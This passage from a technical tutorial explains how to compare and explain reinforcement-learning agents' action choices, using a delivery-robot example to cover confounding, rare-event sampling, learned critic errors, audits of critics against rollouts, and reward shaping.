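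The distortion can reverse the ranking of two treatments. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a clinic where the physician gives treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. If we set the difference between the treatments to 10 percentage points, treatment 0 would cure 40% of all patients and treatment 1 would cure 30%. But the oldest fifth don't recover on either treatment, so the recovery rates in the clinic's records are 0% for treatment 0 and 37.5% for treatment 1.

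Comparing actions within one state, as each row of the junction table does, removes the confounding. The two returns in the wet row, −90 and 9, come from runs that began on the same wet floor, so the wet floor can't explain the difference.

This works only if the two runs start from the same state. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) describes what happens when an algorithm learns from hospital records that group very sick patients with less sick ones. The sicker patients get more treatment and die more often, so the algorithm chooses less treatment for everyone in the group. Two patients with identical vital signs may still differ if only one has already been treated, so the state must also include recent treatment.

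Analysts who have only records can't copy a patient, and they can't be sure the records include everything the doctor noticed. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) calculates how much hidden confounding would cast doubt on which policy is best. An experimenter with a simulator can copy the whole state, including the parts nobody thought to record.

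### How many rollouts it takes to meet a wet floor

Suppose the robot can see whether the floor is wet, but the experimenter can't, because the test software doesn't record it. Each rollout starts a new episode with a 2% chance of a wet floor. The true averages are still 8 for left and 9 for right.

If she runs left 20 times, the chance that every floor is dry is $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$. In that case she measures 10 for left and 9 for right, and reports that left is better by 1, although it is actually worse by 1. She could not detect the error from her data, because all 20 returns are 10 and the usual standard error is therefore zero.

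If the floor is wet in one of the 20 rollouts, the average for left falls to (19 × 10 − 90)/20 = 5, and if it is wet in two, the average falls to 0. So 20 rollouts can give her an average of 10, 5 or 0, but nothing close to the correct 8.

For a 95% chance of meeting at least one wet floor, she needs $0.98^n \le 0.05$, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3$$

or 149 rollouts. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses the same relation in reverse, for small medical trials in which no patient has had an adverse event. After $n$ such patients, the true rate could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, at 95% confidence. For 20 dry floors, this limit is 13.9%. If 13.9% of floors were wet, left would average about −3.9. But the experimenter can't calculate that figure, because she has never seen what a wet floor costs.

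Sampling one wet floor is also not enough to measure the difference well. The return from left has a standard deviation of $100\sqrt{0.02\times 0.98} = 14$, so its average over $n$ rollouts has a standard error of $14/\sqrt{n}$. The estimated difference has the wrong sign whenever fewer than 1% of the sampled floors are wet.

| Rollouts of left | Chance of no wet floor | Chance of the wrong sign | Standard error |
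|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 67% | 3.1 |
| 149 | 5% | 20% | 1.1 |
| 784 | Almost 0 | 1% | 0.5 |

With 784 rollouts, the standard error is half the true gap, which is enough for a rough estimate. Reducing it to a quarter of the gap takes 3,136 rollouts. Sharing random events between the two branches doesn't help, because the action "right" always returns 9 and has no variation to cancel.

Many failures are much rarer than 2%. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 0.036% for a policy that controls the four-legged robot Go2. At that rate, observing one failure takes about 2,800 rollouts on average, and observing 100 takes about 280,000.

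### Usually better, or better on average

Left scores higher than right in 98% of episodes, but its average score is lower. "Left scores better" could mean that left wins more often or that it has the higher average, so an explanation has to make clear which is meant.

The same conflict appears in the earlier example from Liu and colleagues, where one action usually does worse than another by 0.1 but occasionally does better by 0.9, for an average advantage of 0.01. The standard deviation of the difference is 0.31, so it takes about 3,900 pairs of rollouts for the mean to be two standard errors above zero.

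A model trained on such pairs may get the order wrong, however many there are. Liu and colleagues train their controller partly with a ranking loss, which penalises a predicted difference $d$ if it has the wrong sign or is smaller than the observed gap. In their example, the average penalty is 0.196 when $d$ equals the true mean of 0.01, but 0.11 when $d$ is −0.1. Training on this loss alone would therefore lead the model to predict that the second action is better. Minimising the squared error instead would give the correct mean.

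### The ramp

Forcing an action can also put a policy in a situation it never learned to handle. Suppose the dry junction has a third exit, a ramp to a shortcut. A policy trained on the ramp earns 12 by taking it. Our robot has never used a ramp, so when an experimenter forces it up this one, it rolls back, gets stuck for a while and earns 2.

The comparison gives 10 for left and 2 for the ramp. As a consequence claim, this is correct, since this robot really would have earned 8 less on the ramp. But "it avoids the ramp because the ramp scores badly" gets the order of events wrong. The ramp scores badly because the robot never learned to drive on it. (If the robot had tried the ramp once in training, fallen off and never gone back, the fall could be a reason for its preference, but the score of 2 wouldn't reveal that.)

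We can describe the problem using the *optimal action value* $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking $a$ and then following the best possible policy. Suppose the policy trained on the ramp is the best possible one there. Then $Q^*(s,\text{ramp}) = 12$ and $Q^\pi(s,\text{ramp}) = 2$, and the gap of 10 measures how much this robot loses by driving badly after it takes the ramp. Any forced comparison between actions $a$ and $b$ contains two such gaps:

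$$Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,b) = \big[Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b)\big] + \big[Q^*(s,b) - Q^\pi(s,b)\big] - \big[Q^*(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)\big]$$

If $a$ is left and $b$ is the ramp, and the robot already drives the left corridor as well as possible, this becomes 8 = −2 + 10 − 0. The ramp is better by 2, but the robot's inexperience on it makes it look 8 worse than the left corridor.

The optimal value is rarely known, but an experimenter can train a second policy on the unfamiliar states and see how well it does. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) ran this kind of test on Amidar, a maze game in which the player scores by covering line segments while avoiding enemies. They trained a deep Q-network on the ordinary game, then started it in positions it could not have encountered in training. In one example, they filled in a single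 segment before play began, and the agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude even though it started slightly closer to finishing the level.

The agent did worst on boards with several segments already filled and on boards where the player started in a random place, and it mostly stood still on both. Witty and colleagues trained separate agents on each kind of altered board. These agents reached 77% of the original agent's score on unaltered boards with filled segments and 90% with random starts, so most of the original agent's trouble came from not having trained on such boards.

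An agent trained on boards with some enemies removed reached only 14% of the ordinary score, although fewer enemies should make the game easier. Training can fail, so a second policy's score is only a lower bound on what is possible. If the second policy does well, the first policy's low score came at least partly from inexperience, but if the second also does badly, the cause is still uncertain.

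The same test would help explain the −90 on the wet floor. If a policy with plenty of practice on wet floors also got about −90 there, we would have good reason to think the water caused the loss. If it got 5, most of the loss would come from how this robot drives.

### Remedies and what they cost

Within-state pairs are the best starting point for explaining a particular choice. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) use them for language agents that search for evidence before answering a question. Before each run, they restore the agent's tools to their state at the moment of the choice, including parts the agent can't see.

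Two extra runs for every decision would be too expensive, so Meng and colleagues predict most of the differences and replay a random selection to correct the predictions. If $d$ is the predicted difference, $D$ the measured one and $q$ the probability of a replay, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = d + \frac{S}{q}(D - d)$$

where $S$ is 1 if they replay the decision and 0 if they don't. Over many random selections, the errors in the predictions cancel out. On 2,000 decision points where they could calculate the exact answer, the correction reduced the typical error from 0.116 to 0.067.

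Individual estimates can still be far from the true value. Suppose the prediction for the wet junction is 0, the true difference is 99, and the chance of a replay is one in twenty. The estimate is then 0 nineteen times out of twenty and 1,980 the other time. These average to the correct 99, but neither would help someone asking about that junction. Meng and colleagues report that occasional very large corrections of this kind caused training updates to fail.

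Within-state pairs also produce a long list of results that needs summarising. Reporting them by state group avoids most of the problems with a single average. For the robot, we would report that left is better by 1 on dry floors (98% of episodes) and right is better by 99 on wet floors (2%).

Choosing the groups is difficult because small groups contain few rollouts and large ones mix unlike cases. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for data from different people, where pooling makes estimates steadier but pulls them towards the population average. The grouping can also change the learned policy. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used a standard clustering method to sort the measurements of patients with sepsis into 100 groups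 and learned a treatment policy from them. When they repeated the process with different random starting points for the clustering, the new policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices.

Publishing the full distribution of returns reveals rare outcomes that an average hides. When left is forced, the distribution would show a return of 10 in 98% of episodes and −90 in 2%, so readers could decide how much the rare loss matters. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports such distributions, with confidence intervals, for language-model agents. It also resamples a decision from the unchanged policy to see how much the outcome varies when no action is forced.

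That baseline is useful because a single pair of runs can look decisive by chance. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) gives an example in which a coding agent reads a test file and fixes a bug in one run, but reads the documentation instead and fails in another. The measured advantage is 1 − 0 = 1, but the paper cautions that one such pair doesn't establish what the decision contributed. Estimating a distribution takes many more runs, and it still can't show an event that didn't occur in them. For example, if the floor is dry in all 20 runs, the distribution for left is a single bar at 10.

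Rare events call for deliberate sampling. In *importance sampling*, as *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) describes it, the experimenter visits rare states more often than they naturally occur, then reweights the results to undo the distortion. Suppose she makes half of the floors wet and compares left with right on each. A dry pair gets a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 and a wet pair gets 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. The weighted differences are

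$$1.96\times 1 = 1.96 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.04\times(-99) = -3.96$$

They average −1, which is correct, and their standard deviation is 2.96 instead of 14. A standard error of 0.5 now requires about 35 pairs instead of 784.

To do this, she has to know that wet floors matter and how common they are. If she is wrong about their share by one percentage point, her estimate for left changes by 1, which is the whole gap. She may also not know which states to look for. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) finds dangerous situations by learning from the failures of agents that are related to the one being tested but less robust. In simulated driving and humanoid control, this method found failures and estimated their rates in minutes to hours instead of days. It relies on the less robust agents failing in situations that are also difficult for the agent being tested.

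Reweighting can also produce large errors when the data come from existing records, because the weights for successive decisions multiply. Gottesman and colleagues tried it on sepsis records with up to 20 treatment decisions per patient. The true value of any policy had to lie between −100 and 100, but the unadjusted methods gave estimates that were off by many orders of magnitude.

The cheapest remedy is to report how often each combination of state and action occurred. For 1,000 typical episodes from the robot's logs, the counts would look like this:

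| Floor | Left | Right | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 980 | 0 | 0 |
| Wet | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The logs can't support comparisons that involve combinations with zero counts. If someone forces the policy into one of those combinations, it may lack recent experience there, and a learned estimate of the policy's value there may be a guess. Collecting more logs from the same policy would increase the 980 and the 20 but leave the zeros unchanged. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) notes more generally that more runs of one policy don't guarantee a correct estimate for another policy that visits different combinations.

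Counts like these would have revealed a serious problem in the sepsis data. The test set contained 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had received exactly the treatments that the learned policy recommended. These patients also had unusually short stays. One estimator ranked never treating anyone above every other policy, because the only patients who matched that policy were those doctors had left untreated, and they were less ill to begin with.

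Experiments that force the policy to take a given action should also report the number of outcomes for each action, since some actions are possible only in some states. Liu and colleagues have 1,028 outcomes for asking the user and 218 for making irreversible changes, so the plain averages for these two actions cover different sets of decision points.

In a large environment, almost every exact state occurs only once, so we have to count states by group. The robot's table is informative because it has a row for wet floors, and somebody had to suspect that wetness mattered before adding that row.

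## When the action values are learned estimates

Rollouts are slow in a simulator and often impossible with a physical robot, so people who want to explain a policy look for action values that are faster to obtain. Many agents already contain learned estimates, either in the outputs of a deep Q-network or in a critic left over from training. Subtracting two of these takes milliseconds, but the difference, $\hat Q(s,a) - \hat Q(s,b)$, is itself an estimate and can differ from what rollouts would give, even in sign.

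### How a value network learns, and how it goes wrong

The simplest training method runs the policy, records the return $G_t$ that followed each state, and adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big(\hat V(s_t) - G_t\big)^2$$

A single return may depend mostly on chance, but the prediction with the lowest average squared error for a state is the mean return from that state. A flexible enough network with unlimited data would therefore learn $V^\pi$.

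A critic of this kind estimates the value of a state and has no separate output for left and right. To compare actions, we have to get each action's next state from a simulator or a learned model and compute $r + \gamma \hat V(s')$.

Many methods update the network before the episode ends, training it towards $r + \gamma \hat V(s')$, which contains the network's own estimate for the next state. This is called *bootstrapping*. It reduces noise but passes errors in that estimate back to earlier states. If the delivery robot's network overestimates the value of the far end of the left corridor by 5, training will push it to overestimate the value of a left turn at the junction by almost as much.

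Q-learning adds a bias of its own, because its target uses the largest estimate in the next state. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. Each estimate averages 0, but the larger of the two is 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. The usual remedy, double Q-learning, picks the action with one set of estimates and values it with another.

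A network also outputs values for actions it has no data on. The robot's logs contain no left turns on wet floors, so a critic trained on them could output 10 for left and 9 for right on every floor, with zero error on every recorded turn. On a wet floor, it would rate left higher by 1 when left is actually worse by 99.

The correct values also change during training, since $V^\pi$ depends on the current policy. If the robot has just learned to drive up the ramp, a critic trained mostly on older episodes may still output 2 for the ramp instead of 12. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, argue that the true value often changes much faster than the critic's predictions. When they gave the value network more updates per round of training and changed nothing else, the most basic policy-gradient method matched or beat PPO on standard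 simulated control tasks. Some critic error therefore seems to come from updating the critic too few times.

More training won't always help, though. In *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?*, Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2025) studied the cart-pole task, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They removed the suspected sources of error one at a time, first replacing bootstrapped targets with rollouts in a learned model of the cart, then replacing the learned model with the true equations of motion. Even with these correct targets, only 28% of training iterations on average produced a policy that balanced the pole. In one run, the policy from iteration 18 balanced the pole from every starting position, and the policy from iteration 19 failed completely.

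The cause was that the true action values jump up and down between almost identical pole angles. The rollouts were deterministic, so the jumps weren't noise. The network roughly averaged them, which could overrate one push and underrate the other. When Wissmann and colleagues retrained on the same targets with 100 different random seeds, the policies varied widely, and neither training nor validation error predicted which would work. Their network had only 64 hidden units, and a larger one might follow the jumps more closely.

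Larger critics didn't help in a similar test on language models. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) froze a model that solves mathematics problems, so its policy stayed fixed, and trained critics to predict its chance of success from a partial solution. Critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters had very similar errors, and the error at each size varied sharply across ten random seeds. Shan and colleagues argue that some value functions need more computation than one pass through a network can perform. They found that critics that wrote out some reasoning before giving a score were more accurate and ranked actions more reliably.

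### A small error can still reverse the order

An explanation of the form "right scores better than left" needs only the difference between two values. Suppose the robot's critic gives these estimates:

| Floor | True returns (left, right) | Estimates (left, right) | True difference | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 10, 9 | 9.4, 9.6 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Wet | −90, 9 | −60, 9 | −99 | −69 |

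The critic ranks the turns in the wrong order on dry floors, where each estimate is off by only 0.6, but in the right order on wet floors, where its estimate for left is off by 30.

To see why, let $e_a = \hat Q(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the error for action $a$ and $\bar e$ the average error over the $K$ actions. Then

$$\sum_a e_a^2 = K\bar e^{\,2} + \sum_a (e_a - \bar e)^2$$

The first term is the error shared by every action, which cancels when we subtract one action value from another. The second is the error in the differences between actions. On the dry floor, the errors are −0.6 and 0.6, so the total is 0.72, all from the second term. A critic that output 15 and 14 would have a total of 50, about seventy times as much, but it would still rank the actions correctly because all of that error would be in the first term.

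True differences between action values are often small compared with the values themselves. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that in the video game Seaquest, a trained agent's average state value was about 15, while the average gap between its best and second-best actions was about 0.04. An error of 0.3% in one estimate could therefore reverse the order of the two actions. The paper warns that small amounts of noise in training can make such an agent switch actions abruptly.

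How accurate do the differences have to be? Liu and colleagues, whose controller for tool-using agents relies on learned values, give a simple bound. Let $a^*$ be the action with the highest true value and $\hat a$ the one with the highest estimate. Suppose that for every action $a$,

$$\Big|\big[\hat Q(s,a^*) - \hat Q(s,a)\big] - \big[Q^\pi(s,a^*) - Q^\pi(s,a)\big]\Big| \le \epsilon$$

Then choosing $\hat a$ loses at most $\epsilon$ compared with choosing $a^*$. Since $\hat a$ has the highest estimate, $\hat Q(s,a^*) - \hat Q(s,\hat a)$ is at most 0. The true difference is at most $\epsilon$ larger than the estimated one, so $Q^\pi(s,a^*) - Q^\pi(s,\hat a) \le \epsilon$. So if the best action's true value exceeds every other action's by more than $\epsilon$, it must also have the highest estimate.

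On the dry floor, the estimated difference is off by 1.2. The bound therefore allows a loss of up to 1.2, and an agent that followed these estimates would turn right and lose 1. To guarantee a left turn, the error in the difference must be less than 1. Estimating each value to within 0.5 is not quite enough, because the two errors can have opposite signs and add up to 1 in the difference. On the wet floor, the bound guarantees the correct turn even if the difference is off by 98.

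The bound applies to one state at a time, and a low average error doesn't supply the $\epsilon$ it needs. On the turns that the trained policy actually makes, this critic's average error is 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0 ≈ 0.59, which is about 6% of a typical return. It nevertheless prefers the worse turn in 98% of episodes. (An average can also hide a huge error on rare floors, for the same reason that averages of returns can.)

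Liu and colleagues don't claim that their own controller satisfies the condition, and their training records show why measuring the loss isn't enough. Over 120 training runs, the median correlation between the controller's loss and the quality of its decisions was −0.082, which is close to zero. In 36 of the runs, the decisions improved while the loss got worse.

### Checking critics against rollouts

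Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, did an early check of this kind on agents that control simulated bodies. In a walking task, the value networks' predictions were off by about 50% compared with actual returns. The networks did well at predicting the kind of targets they were trained on, even unseen ones, but those targets were partly based on the networks' own earlier estimates.

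The agents still needed these networks, because agents trained without one earned almost ten times less reward. That sounds contradictory, but PPO and similar methods use the critic mainly to reduce noise. They subtract its value $b(s)$ from the return before adjusting the policy, and on average the subtraction has no effect on the direction of the adjustment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(a\mid s)\, b(s)\big] = b(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = 0$$

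The last step holds because the probabilities always sum to 1. A mediocre critic can therefore be very useful in training, so an agent's success is only weak evidence that its critic's values are accurate.

Ilyas and colleagues measured errors in the values themselves. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) tested comparisons between actions, using language models trained with PPO to solve mathematics problems. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution, estimated the value of each by averaging 256 rollouts, and checked how often the value network gave the best step its highest score. The network was close to chance (20%) for most of training and improved slightly later.

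Some of the five steps were probably near-ties. Most steps in these solutions barely change the chance of success, and the difference between two values near one half, each estimated from 256 rollouts, has a standard error of about 0.04. But near-ties can't be the whole explanation, because Kazemnejad and colleagues' own method, which replaces the network with a few fresh rollouts from each step (nine by default), picked the best step with consistently high accuracy on the same test.

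The same value networks scored well on the usual measure, explained variance, which is roughly the share of the variation in returns that a network predicts. Their scores were between 0.7 and 0.9. A network can score well on this measure just by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and each possible next step raises or lowers that chance by 5 percentage points. A value network that distinguishes only the two types of problem can't separate good steps from bad ones, but it still accounts for 0.16/(0.16 + 0.0025), or 98%, of the variance in the true values.

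Results on whole solutions are consistent with this. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) reports that, at the last position measured, an ordinary PPO critic assigned a higher value to a successful response than to an unsuccessful one 78% of the time. That is much better than chance, but the comparison is between different responses rather than alternative actions in one state.

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines how the critic's values change within a response. When a language model adds a step to its solution, there is only one possible next state and usually no reward until the end. With no discounting, the step's advantage is therefore the change in state value, $V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$. Li and colleagues estimated these values at many points, using 128 to 256 continuations for each. These estimates often jumped sharply from one point to the next, while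 the critic's values stayed almost flat, so the critic gave nearly every step an advantage close to zero. Li and colleagues call this *value flattening* and also found it in FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a grid with holes, where it got worse as the grid got larger.

Part of their explanation comes from the training loss. With a single reward $R$ at the end, the critic has the same target at every position in a response. If its predictions are $v_1, \dots, v_T$ with mean $\bar v$, then

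$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

The second term is the variance of the predictions, so the loss penalises any change in predicted value within the response. Suppose a successful response has $R = 1$ and the critic predicts 0.2 for the first half and 0.8 for the second, because a good idea appears in the middle. The loss is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Predicting 0.5 throughout would give a loss of 0.25.

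This penalty can't be the full cause. Over enough responses, the true values still give the lowest average loss, because good states lead to success more often than bad ones. Something else must keep the critic from learning those values. Li and colleagues point to the overlap between neighbouring states, which differ by a single token (a word or part of a word). Training on all of them produces many near-identical updates, which can make the predicted values more alike.

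Their remedy trains the critic at only a few widely spaced positions, normally 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through a response. It reduced the squared error in the critic's values by 36%, 11% and 21% at those positions. The critic may not have improved as much at positions it wasn't trained on, though its error was also lower over the six complete value profiles that Li and colleagues show. Spacing seems to matter more than the number of positions. The trained model's average score on mathematics tests rose from 37.60% to 45.57% with the three fixed positions, but was 36.59% with three random ones.

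Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested only whether the critic gets the direction of each change in value right. In one response, the model went from a correct step to the false claim that an equation had a single solution. The chance of success estimated from rollouts fell by 0.992, but the critic's value rose by 0.036. For the systematic test, they took 512 responses at each stage of training, estimated the value at nine points in each response from 128 continuations per point, and compared the sign of each change with the critic's. The critic was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last.

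Their alternative critic builds on Bayes' rule. If $V$ is the probability of success, then adding token $a_t$ changes its log-odds by

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} - \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} = \log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}$$

The right-hand side measures how much more likely the model is to write this token in a run that will succeed than in one that will fail. The TPPO critic outputs one number per token and adds them up, so it models the changes directly. Wang and colleagues trained different critics on the same fixed policy. The standard versions got the sign of the change right 50.5% and 50.7% of the time, and the TPPO critic got it right 52.7% of the time. Ignoring changes smaller than one standard error raised the TPPO figure to 53.9%. This is a real improvement, but the critic still gets 46% of the remaining signs wrong, which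 makes it a bad source of explanations for individual steps.

Other critics have done better. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, tested one on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. They tried several actions from the same state and ran three continuations after each. Among the 195 pairs of actions whose success rates differed, the critic ordered 57% correctly. Its accuracy was 53% on the half of the pairs with the smallest gaps between its two values, and 71% on the quarter with the largest gaps. In 12 pairs, one action succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none, and the critic ordered 11 of these correctly.

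The 57% probably understates the critic's accuracy, because three continuations per action give only a noisy estimate of which action is better. If two actions have true success rates of 60% and 50%, three runs of each will often rank them in the wrong order. When their measured rates differ, even a perfect critic would agree with the measured order only about 63% of the time.

Gao and colleagues also used the critic to choose actions. At every step, the policy proposed four actions, the researchers tried each one in a copy of the game, and the agent took the one that led to the state with the highest critic value. The success rate was 70.4%, compared with 56.9% when the agent took the most common of the four proposals. As the bound suggests, a critic that is often wrong about small differences can still be useful for choosing actions if it gets most of the large ones right.

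A critic for a robot-control method did better still. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a critic to decide how many planned actions to carry out before planning again. On one puzzle task, the critic correctly ordered 91% of the pairs whose rollout returns differed significantly. Always preferring the longer plan would have scored 74%, which is a fairer baseline than the 50% expected from random guessing.

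### An audit of the estimates

These results vary too much for anyone to trust a critic, or dismiss one, without checking it on the agent in question. A basic audit could go as follows:

1. Sample states that the policy visits, and add some from rare but important groups such as wet floors.
2. Choose the actions to compare before looking at the critic's estimates.
3. Estimate each action's value with rollouts, using the continuation policy that the critic is supposed to describe.
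4. Compute the critic's value for each action in the same states.
5. Compare the signs of the differences and the ranking of the actions, and measure how much return an agent would lose by taking the critic's favourite.
6. Report near-ties separately, with the number of pairs in each group.

The number of rollouts should depend on how precise the differences need to be. Li and colleagues start with 128 rollouts per state and add 64 at a time until the 95% confidence interval is within ±0.04 or they reach 256. This uses fewer rollouts on states where success is almost certain or almost impossible. When the success rate is near one half, sampling stops at 256 with an interval of about ±0.06, so differences of a few percentage points will remain uncertain.

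Near-ties need their own row because the sign of a tiny measured difference is mostly chance. If half the pairs are exact ties and the critic orders all the others correctly, it will score about 75% overall, and a reader could mistake it for a mediocre critic. Wang and colleagues divide each measured change by its standard error and report results for changes larger than one standard error, along with the number of such changes. At the last checkpoint, 1,339 of 4,096 changes exceeded this limit for the ordinary PPO critic. The limit is lenient, since about 32% of exact ties would pass it by chance, compared with about 5% for a limit of two standard errors.

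The filter must use the rollouts, not the critic. Keeping only pairs to which the critic assigns very different values helps show when to trust a large estimated difference, but it can exclude pairs whose true values differ widely but that the critic rates about the same.

An auditor needs fresh rollouts to estimate the loss in step 5. If she picks the action with the highest noisy average and reports that average as the action's value, she will overestimate it, just as the maximum in Q-learning does. She can instead use half the rollouts to pick the best action and the other half to measure how much better it is than the action the critic ranks highest.

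For the critic in the table above, the audit would report the wrong sign with a loss of 1 on dry floors, and the right sign with no loss on wet floors. Combining the two rows would be misleading whether they are weighted by episodes, where 2% of the critic's comparisons are correct, or by type of floor, where 50% are.

### When a wrong estimate is the right explanation

An audit tests whether the critic's value estimates support a consequence claim. Whether they support a decision claim is a separate question, and their accuracy can be irrelevant to it.

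Suppose robot A chooses its turns using the estimates in the table. On a dry floor, it compares 9.4 for left with 9.6 for right and turns right. "It turned right because it rated right higher" is a faithful explanation, even though the rating is wrong. Rollouts would correctly show that left is better by 1, but this can't explain why the robot turned right. If an engineer replaced the robot's estimates with the more accurate ones before explaining the turn, her explanation would leave out the actual reason for it.

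The cart-pole controllers, for example, pushed the cart in whichever direction had the higher estimated value, so the bad estimates after iteration 19 explain why the controller at that point kept pushing the wrong way. Anyone trying to repair it would need to see both those estimates and the true values.

The reverse happens when an agent has an accurate critic and doesn't use it, like robot B with a critic stored on its computer. Gao and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence of this in a trained agent. Using the critic's values to select actions raised the success rate by 13.5 percentage points. It would have changed nothing if the policy had already been choosing whichever action led to the state with the highest critic value. The critic had an unfair advantage, because it was given the actual result of each action before the agent had to choose. But when a learned model predicted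 the results instead, the success rate was still 66.4%. The critic's values explain the choices of the combined system, where they select the action, but they explain the original policy's choices poorly.

A critic that plays no part in the final choice of action may still have influenced training. If it overrated left turns for a week, its errors could have changed how strongly the updates favoured each turn, and an explanation of how training shaped the policy might need to include them. The finished critic may not show these errors, since later training may have corrected them. An investigator would need saved copies of the critic from that week, and would also have to check whether the errors affected the policy.

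## What a value difference leaves out: expected outcomes and kinds of reward

A value difference is only one number, even when it is accurate and the agent actually chooses by it. On a wet floor, turning right is better than turning left by 99, but the robot's operator can't tell from that whether a left turn would damage the robot, lose the parcel or just take a very long time. Several methods fill this gap by splitting the value into parts, usually with some check that the parts agree with the whole, though it is easy to read too much into those checks.

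### Two routes with the same value

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) want explanations that describe the future events behind an agent's action values. They argue that nobody can recover these events from an ordinary agent after training, and give a small decision tree as proof. Each episode starts in state $s_0$ and lasts two steps, with no reward for the first step and no discounting.

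| First action | Next state | Reward for then taking $a_0$ | Reward for then taking $a_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | $s_1$ | 2 | 1 |
| $a_1$ | $s_2$ | 1 | 2 |

The best routes through $s_1$ and $s_2$ each earn 2. Both first actions therefore have an optimal value of 2, and someone who knows only that $s_0$ is worth 2 can't tell which route the agent will take.

The theorem is much broader than this. Under it, "it is not possible to produce a post-hoc interpretation" in any environment with more than one optimal policy. But if we have the tree and the agent's full table of action values, we can predict what follows each first action. After $a_0$ the agent reaches $s_1$, where its values are 2 and 1, so it takes $a_0$ again. After $a_1$ it reaches $s_2$ and takes $a_1$. We don't know only how the agent breaks the tie at the start, and we can find that out by running it.

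The problem remains even without several optimal policies. If we lower the best reward in $s_2$ to 1.9, only one optimal policy is left and the theorem no longer applies, but someone who sees the number 2 without the tree still can't tell what the agent will do to earn it. The example shows that action values alone don't determine outcomes. It doesn't rule out simulating a known policy in a known environment, as van der Waa and colleagues did.

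*CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) shows that the parts of a controller's return can be predicted after training, without changing the controller. One of its test cases is a controller that chooses the picture quality of streamed video. Patel et al. run the trained controller on recorded network conditions and train a separate neural network to predict three parts of its return: picture quality, changes in quality, and stalling. On held-out recordings, the predictions were closer to the actual returns than those of two sampling methods, even for actions the controller would not have chosen. If we replaced the rewards with counts of visited states, the same approach would estimate which states the policy goes on to visit.

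Yau and colleagues are right, though, to ask what an agent learned in training, which may differ from what would happen now. Suppose robot A learned a low value for the left corridor because of a leaking pipe that somebody has since fixed. A simulation of today's building would show a dry corridor and a return of 10. Neither the simulation nor the low value itself would show the old puddles that lowered the value.

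### Different rewards with the same differences

Different reward functions can also produce exactly the same value differences between actions. Engineers often add rewards to guide an agent while it learns, a practice called reward shaping. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studies when this leaves the best policy unchanged.

Let $\Phi(s)$ be any function of the state, such as closeness to the destination. At every step, add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward. The total addition over an episode is

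$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \cdots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the last term vanishes if $\Phi$ is zero at the end of the episode. What remains depends only on the starting state, so

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s), \qquad Q'(s,a) - Q'(s,b) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$$

If $\Phi$ is 50 at the dry junction, the values of left and right change from 10 and 9 to −40 and −41. Left is still better by 1. An investigator who measures that difference can't tell whether the engineers rewarded the robot for getting closer to its destination.

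Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy in every environment. Suppose the robot earned a point whenever it moved towards the lift and lost nothing when it backed away. It could then collect points by going back and forth. With a potential-based reward, the robot loses the points it earned by approaching when it backs away (apart from discounting), so it gains nothing by going back and forth.

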